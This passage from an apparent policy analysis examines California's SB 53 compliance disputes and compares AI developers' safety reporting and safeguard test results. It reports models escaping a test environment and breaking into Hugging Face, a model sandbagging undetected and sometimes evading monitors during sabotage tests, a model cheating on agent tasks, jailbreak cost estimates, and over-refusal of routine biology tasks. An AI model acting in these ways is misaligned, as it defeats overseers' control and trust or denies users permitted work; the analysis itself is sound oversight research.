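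The requirements in a framework may matter more than whether a developer has one. Meta has to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and defending that judgment takes many pages. xAI can report a model's result against its limit on lying in one row of a table. Meta's reports also began to cover loss of control after the company updated its framework.

If leadership were the main cause, reporting should change when new managers arrive, and in ways that the framework does not require. Meta fits this pattern well. Its detailed reports began with the new lab, which has its own preparedness and alignment team, and about 100 of the first report's 156 pages cover matters other than catastrophic risk. At xAI, Elon Musk remained in charge, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But leadership is a suspiciously flexible explanation, since one can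 nearly always find a change in management near a change in behavior.

If the law caused the changes, they should appear at both companies around the start of 2026, mainly in what the law requires. xAI's record fits this best, since the company rewrote its framework for California and its lag fell from 42 days to six and then apparently to zero. Meta's record fits less well because its first report under the new law was 20 days late. The law also cannot explain why Meta wrote so much more about danger than xAI did, since both companies had to follow it.

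Stronger models probably contributed too, because a company has more to explain when its model needs special safeguards. But Grok 4 had already beaten expert virologists in 2025, and xAI covered all the model's risks in seven pages.

The law probably did more than xAI's framework to get the company to publish its reports on time, and Meta's new lab probably did more than Meta's framework to make its reports more thorough. Two companies are too few to be confident of either conclusion. Meta may provide a better test soon, because Mark Zuckerberg has promised that the Muse family will include open-weight models. Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark depended on safeguards that users of those models will be able to remove.

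## Disputes over compliance with California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to publish much of what they previously published voluntarily. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking this law with a coding model in February and again with three system cards between June and September. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. The disputes are about how much a company's own framework commits it to do.

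### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can change them, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

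A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

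The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
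- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

These definitions would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A "limited release" to paying subscribers and an "experimental" release to the public would therefore both count. The law defines frontier models by computing power, so OpenAI could no longer exempt a model like GPT-4.1 simply because its other models were better. But developers often keep their computing figures private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which models the law covers.

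Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption does not cover a developer's failure to follow its framework.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model.

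The European rules are older. The EU's AI Act has required the leading developers to have a policy of this kind since August 2025, and the code of practice gives them a way to comply. Signatories to the code record their risk assessments and safeguards in a report on each model. The risks they must consider include harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover.

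### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the rating as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's accusation five days later. The argument runs as follows:

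1. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework.
2. That framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.
3. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating.
4. OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.
5. OpenAI therefore broke the law.

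OpenAI disputed the claim about what its framework required. It wrote in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It also wrote that it had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

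OpenAI's version is reasonable as safety policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plans after an hour is unlikely to escape from the company or sabotage months of research. But OpenAI had to explain the autonomy condition in a system card because readers could not find it clearly in the framework. OpenAI acknowledged that the text could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

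OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was also thin. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for this capability and no settled threshold. The card also describes CAISI tests in which the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. These results cast some doubt on OpenAI's argument, but they don't establish that the model could work alone for that long, because CAISI's experts may have been guiding it.

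OpenAI nearly conceded that the safeguards were missing. It had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It also said the monitoring suggested that the models had a low tendency toward misalignment.

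On this evidence, the Midas Project had the better reading of the framework, though OpenAI may well have been right that the immediate danger was small. The framework's wording matters more under SB 53. OpenAI did not need to amend the framework if its note only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the note changed the requirement, the company arguably had to publish a modified framework and justify the change. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

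### The autonomy defense after July

The autonomy defense became harder to use in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*). These were newer models, so the break-in is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

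Johnston and others also thought that the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston conceded that this was uncertain, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified.

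By September, OpenAI had accepted that its newest model needed the safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required them even for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, tested alignment before allowing internal use, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with alerts to staff who could stop it. It also paused work that did not yet meet these standards. This was much closer to what the Midas Project had asked for in February.

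### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The September accusation concerns a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May. OpenAI designated it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework for the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

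This division may matter in court. SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI now applies that label to the newer document. If OpenAI now broke a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the promise was voluntary.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, set out the new accusation:

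1. OpenAI must follow the Frontier Governance Framework.
2. In that framework, it undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each.
3. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not give any tiers.
4. OpenAI rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, which has no category for loss of control.
5. Each of the three releases therefore broke the law.

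OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It told Fortune that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that it had used the newer framework to explain how its existing practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

The framework supports some parts of the accusation better than others. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than a promise to assign four tiers to every model. It defined no tiers for one of the four risks. The table compares the tiers with the ratings that OpenAI publishes.

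| Risk | Tiers in the governance framework | Nearest published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tier 2 resembles High; tier 3 resembles Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tier 2 resembles High; tier 3 resembles Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Partial, through AI self-improvement |

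For cyberattacks and biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra's card mostly just lacks the tier labels. The definition of tier 3 for cyberattacks is very close to that of Critical, so readers can work out the tier from the card. The lack of a tier for manipulation is also at most a minor violation, since OpenAI had no tier to assign.

The framework also does not require OpenAI to include tiers in a system card. OpenAI wrote that it records its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report, and that it publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". The Midas Project's case is therefore weak if it rests only on the cards omitting tiers.

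It is stronger on loss of control because the statute lists a model evading human control as one of the catastrophic risks. A large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, the public should be able to find the conclusion somewhere, but the replies Forlini quotes give no location.

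At launch, OpenAI devoted about 50 pages of the Astra card to the model's alignment and to how well people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. A tier would record whether OpenAI judged "sometimes" close enough to "reliably", but OpenAI did not publish one. This differs from most complaints about system cards, which concern verdicts without enough evidence.

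OpenAI's later changes did not resolve this. The Astra card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists corrections and new appendices but no tiers. The capability chapters in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, again follow the Preparedness Framework's categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement partly fills the gap because the governance framework treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control.

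If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI, so the fine would be trivial. The reputational damage from a finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt the company more.

### Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

The Midas Project has also criticized other developers. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run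 additional safety evaluations.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. This is plausible but unproven, because more reasoning time can also raise scores on a test like this. Even if Google's account is right, more than doubling a score looks like the kind of change its framework was meant to cover.

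Anthropic has been criticized for making its legal commitments easy to keep. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines risk tiers but does not attach binding safeguards to them. This arrangement does not violate SB 53, which lets companies set their own rules. OpenAI adopted a similar one five months later.

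Meta and SpaceXAI may have published their reports late, which outsiders can check far more easily than a disputed phrase in a framework. The law requires a transparency report by the day of deployment, but Meta's report on Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the model's release, and SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after. The delays would be violations only if the models exceed the computing threshold and the companies had not already published the required summaries elsewhere. Meta could point to the assurance in its launch post, though that is a very short summary.

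The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made complaints about Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Because these complaints all come from one group, the number of accusations against each company partly reflects where that group has chosen to look.

### Who checks compliance

SB 53 does not provide for routine checks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first two disputes fit that prediction, since both became public through a watchdog and the press. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

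SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on serious risks and report them to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These provisions might not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, although other state laws could.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, at a time when legislating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. They call the law a critical first step, but think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They leave some basic questions open, including which companies the law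 should cover and how detailed a framework should be. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met that description. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will be anonymized, so it may contain little information about individual companies.

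OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now wants California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company had called for mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought such rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford to comply.

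Outside auditors could do some of the checking. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it does not require an audit. Gallagher reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is starting to build the means for independent checks. An auditor could see the internal assessments that the Midas Project has to guess at, but an audit against a vague framework would be easy to pass. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards, as they do in accounting, but Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards now.

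### Effects on the comparison between developers

Before 2026, publishing a system card mostly reflected a company's own choices or voluntary pledges. A card that a large developer published this year may show only that it obeyed the law. Publishing on time is therefore weaker evidence that a safety framework changed a company's behavior. The depth of a card is more informative, because SB 53 requires only summaries. A developer that publishes 50 pages of test results on dangerous capabilities is doing far more than the law requires.

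Under the law, a developer that adopts a framework also opens itself to accusations of breaking it. OpenAI faced a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because it had published a threshold, rated the model against it and described its safeguards in enough detail for critics to find a gap. Z.ai did not rate GLM-5 against any threshold, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its own rule. A developer large enough for the law to cover could violate it by having no framework, but smaller companies and those with less computing power have no such duty. Counting alleged violations would therefore reflect badly on the companies that disclose the most.

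That gives companies a reason to promise less. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that its binding commitments created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. A legal penalty adds to that pressure, and a company can reduce it by writing a vaguer framework.

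## Expert scorecards and the comparison of adopters with non-adopters

Expert scorecards are fairer to open companies than a count of alleged violations, because reviewers grade every company on the same list of practices. Adopters score far higher than non-adopters on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the scorecard that covers all nine developers. The gap is smaller on most other measures, and several things besides safety frameworks could explain it.

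### How the index works

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. xAI did not, though it had answered the one for the previous edition.

Seven outside experts graded the evidence, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety. Each reviewer covered the domains closest to their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The indicators had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could largely ignore one that seemed trivial. A company's score in each domain was the average of the reviewers' grades,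 converted to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), and its overall score was the average of its six domain scores.

This design has two drawbacks. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The four indicators on safety frameworks together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's scores. The last row compares each of the five adopters with each of the four non-adopters and counts the pairs, out of 20, in which the adopter did better. A tie counts as half.

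| Developer | Framework | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
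| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | No | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Pairs won by adopters | – | 18 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 17.5 | 19 |

### Eighteen pairs out of twenty

Adopters average 1.78 and non-adopters 0.64. The adopter has the higher overall score in 18 of the 20 pairs. In the other two, xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba because of the current harms domain, where reviewers failed it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. xAI's letter grades in the other five domains are slightly better than those of both companies.

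However, scores differ more among adopters than between the two groups. Anthropic is 2.01 points ahead of xAI, while the group averages are 1.15 points apart.

If having a framework had nothing to do with a company's score, the adopters would get at least 18 wins about 3% of the time. There are 126 ways to pick five companies out of nine, and only 4 of them give the chosen five that many wins: the top five, the top four plus either the sixth or the seventh, and the top three plus the fifth and sixth.

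Most companies decided for themselves whether to write a framework, and whatever led Anthropic to write the first one may also have led it to test and publish more. The low probability of luck is not evidence against this or any other explanation besides luck. The calculation would be strong evidence for frameworks if companies had been assigned them at random.

The reviewers also gave direct credit for frameworks, since one of the six domains grades the framework itself. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies without one gained marks there mainly for signing commitments. Adopters win all 20 pairs in that domain almost by definition. Another domain includes an indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework. If the framework domain is excluded and the letter grades from the other five are averaged, adopters still win 18 of the 20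 pairs, although xAI's lead over DeepSeek becomes tiny.

Risk assessment is the domain closest to system cards, and in every pair the adopter scored higher than the non-adopter. All four non-adopters got an F because they had published almost nothing for the reviewers to assess.

On current harms, adopters win only 14 pairs. Of the 126 possible groups of five companies, 28 would do at least that well, so luck could easily explain the result. This domain depends less on what companies disclose about their own tests because it includes outside benchmarks of released models.

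It is also a noisy measure because it covers privacy, watermarks, military contracts and publicly reported incidents. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides, and Meta over children's safety. Companies with more users tend to have more such incidents, whatever they do about biological weapons, so the count of 14 wins may understate how well adopters' models resist catastrophic misuse.

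### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second scorecard gives adopters a smaller lead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their flagship models. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

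This index includes eight of the nine developers compared here. Z.ai did not respond to the invitation. The risk column covers five indicators, including whether the company tested for risks before release, published the results at the same time and named its outside evaluators.

| Developer and model | Framework in mid-2025 | Weights | Total score | Risk indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Closed | 46 | 60% |
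| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Closed | 41 | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Closed | 35 | 60% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | Open | 32 | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Open | 31 | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | Open | 26 | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | Closed | 18 | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Draft only | Closed | 14 | 0% |

If xAI counts as an adopter, adopters average 33 points and non-adopters 25, and the adopter scores higher in 11 of the 15 pairings of an adopter with a non-adopter. Assigning the labels at random would produce a result at least this favorable to adopters about one time in five. The eight-point gap is also smaller than the average rise of 9.7 points in companies' totals after they saw their first scores and sent in corrections or new disclosures.

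Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company can gain points for disclosing its energy use, training data or organization chart, none of which a safety framework requires. On the five risk indicators, adopters win 12 of 15 pairs, counting each tie as half a win, which is slightly better than on the whole index.

IBM came first with 95 points and met all five risk indicators, even though it has no safety framework by METR's count. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were consistently more open than those selling to consumers, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions. IBM's flagship was a small model, so its risks were probably easier to report on than a frontier model's. Still, its score is good evidence that a company can be very transparent without a framework.

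### The study of the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledge. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using only what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

Only four of the nine developers in this comparison had signed, so the study contains no non-adopters from China or France. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. Meta did not yet have a safety framework but scored higher than all ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, the highest-scoring of which was IBM at 53%.

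The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the study's cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices were already closer to what the pledge required. If so, their higher scores are not evidence that signing changed what they did.

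The scores also depend somewhat on interpretation. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the entries, partly because the commitments were vague. The study gave no credit for anything a company did in private, although public reporting was only one of the eight commitments.

### Tests of released models

Researchers can test released models themselves instead of relying on what companies disclose. Most of these tests measure safeguards, meaning how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests when someone tries to get around its defenses. They don't show whether the developer tested the model's dangerous capabilities before release, but a company can't improve its result by writing a better report.

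*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compares four models, all from adopters, under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks. The table shows the results alongside each developer's risk-assessment grade in the AI Safety Index.

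| Model | Developer's risk-assessment grade | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | C+ | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | C+ | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | C+ | Below $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | D- | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

The costs differ more than 100-fold among companies that all have safety frameworks. A company can evidently describe its tests well and still sell a poorly protected model. Google DeepMind earned the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its model's safeguards were far weaker on this test.

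The dollar figures are rough estimates that assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and little expertise, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker could do better. FAR.AI also tested only a selection of known attacks, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses it did not find.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is much larger, with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It estimates the chance that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse will succeed. In November 2026 this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

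Attackers can try more than once, which makes both numbers more serious than they look. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban an account long before it makes that many.

Models from a single developer can differ widely too. In reports it published less than a week apart, Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of ordinary agent tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google DeepMind's framework cannot explain that difference. The tracker has biological-misuse results for 54 models, so it is a promising source for comparing adopters with non-adopters, provided that the comparison accounts for this variation.

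The available comparisons with non-adopters are mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from five public safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97, and the Google and Meta models each averaged 0.91. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 0.87, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 at 0.84. Most of the spread came from one test, HarmBench, on which GPT-5 scored 0.98, R1 0.47 and Grok 4 0.40.

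Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scored 92.3 for resistance to attack on the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5. In July, F5 had scored the older Qwen3.5 at 81.1 and GPT-5.5 at 78.5. F5 sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favor Alibaba.

xAI's results are the hardest to reconcile. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of FAR.AI's four models, but Grok 4.7 came third on F5's leaderboard. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the best model at refusing disguised biological hazards in a test by the biotechnology company LatchBio. xAI may have improved its safeguards between versions, or the tests may measure different things.

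Refusal rates can also mislead. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 setups, models refused 1% to 62% of the hazardous tasks and 7% to 74% of the routine ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, which suggests that the topic of biology triggered refusals more than the danger did.

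The results of even a well-designed test may go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that companies were adjusting their safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. A convincing comparison of adopters and non-adopters would need repeated tests of many models under the same conditions.

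### Safety-minded companies may adopt first

Companies that already cared about catastrophic risk may have been the first to write frameworks. The earlier an adopter published its framework, the higher its score in the AI Safety Index, from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI.

One would expect this pattern if a company's concern about safety caused both early adoption and good reporting. One would also expect it if frameworks worked slowly, since the earliest adopters have had the most time to build testing teams and learn from their mistakes. Meta's score of 67% on the White House commitments favors the first explanation, because Meta outscored most signers before it had a framework.

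Repeated scores for the same companies, before and after adoption, would help to separate the two. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes close to providing them. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta adopted a framework and its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Mistral did not adopt one, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Meta's drop was eight points smaller, but this is very weak evidence because the comparison covers only two companies and the scorers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged.

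Companies that adopt a framework only to comply with SB 53 would be more informative, because if they start running more tests, their prior attitude cannot be the reason. But SB 53 also requires transparency reports, so researchers would have to look for changes beyond the law's minimum, such as tests for new dangers or earlier access for outside evaluators.

### More capable developers have more to test

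Companies whose models could plausibly help with a biological weapon have more reason to test them than companies well behind the frontier. The leading developers also have more money and staff for testing, so a framework could be a result of a company's size and success.

This probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models and have the three highest scores in the AI Safety Index.

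Capability alone does not explain the large differences in reporting, however. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be roughly level with GPT-5, for which OpenAI had published safety tests and outside evaluations, but DeepSeek released V4 without any comparable results. V4 arguably added less new risk, because GPT-5 was close to the frontier when it was released and V4 was not. That is a fair argument for doing fewer tests, but not a very good one for reporting none, especially when anyone can download the model.

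xAI is a problem for this explanation from the other side. Grok 4 beat expert virologists on a written test in 2025, yet xAI reported much less about its models than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Money does not settle the matter either. IBM estimated the total cost of its flagship model at $10 million, according to Wan and colleagues, and still disclosed more than any frontier developer.

A better test would match models by their scores on the same dangerous-capability evaluations and then compare what each developer published in the first month after release. It would also need the number of people who work on safety testing at each company, which few developers disclose. If the gap between adopters and non-adopters disappeared among matched models from companies with similar resources, model capability and company size would be the better explanation.

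### Country and law

All five adopters are American and none of the four non-adopters are, so no statistical method can separate the effect of adopting a framework from the effect of country with these nine scores alone.

The Future of Life Institute describes poor safety as a global problem because one company each from America, China and Europe received a failing grade. This is a useful warning against national stereotypes, but a company's country may still affect its score, since the four highest-scoring companies are all American.

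Regulation can also raise a non-adopter's score. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. Its staff gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they would not judge those companies only by American disclosure practices. Without that summary, the gap between adopters and non-adopters might have been larger.

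Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) makes a broader comparison of nine American companies and four others. The American companies scored higher on average, mainly because they disclosed more about how people use a model after release and how the company is held accountable. A company's country may therefore matter less for reports on dangerous capabilities than for other kinds of openness. The two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, were also American.

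Researchers would need companies that break the pattern, namely frontier developers outside America with a framework and American ones without one. American developers without a framework are disappearing because of California's law. DeepSeek is now an example of a developer outside America with one, and its next few releases will be the most useful evidence yet. If DeepSeek starts to publish detailed test results while Alibaba and Z.ai do not, Chinese regulation and business culture cannot fully explain the difference. However, DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment before it adopted the framework, so its reporting might have improved anyway.

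### Open weights

Most of the non-adopters release the weights of their main models, while most adopters now keep theirs closed. Releasing weights could lower a company's scores, because an open-weight developer has fewer safeguards to describe. The AI Safety Index also has an indicator for preventing users from removing a model's protections through further training, which is much harder once users have the weights.

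Testers for Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index launched on 1 December, ran open-weight models without separate safety filters but tested closed models through their developers' own services. This is a sensible way to measure what a motivated attacker would face, but two equally well-trained models could get different scores because only one has a filter.

Among the three developers with open weights, Meta had a framework and scored 31 for transparency, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta's framework therefore came with no clear advantage. Among the closed developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than Mistral, but xAI did not. These comparisons are only suggestive because each group has so few companies.

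Developers can release model weights and still disclose a lot, as IBM does with the highest score in the transparency index's history. There is a good argument that open-weight developers should test more carefully than closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that leading open models trail the best closed models in cyber capability, but warned that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a persistent and irreversible risk.

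Comparing open and closed models from the same company would best show whether open release affects reporting. If Meta reports on its promised open-weight Muse models in as much detail as on its closed models, open weights are probably not the reason other developers don't report. If its reports on the open models are less detailed, that would suggest that part of the gap between adopters and non-adopters comes from whether they release their weights.

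### Disclosure mistaken for testing

The AI Safety Index may measure which companies publish their tests more than which companies run them. A company with a large testing program that it keeps private could still get an F for risk assessment.

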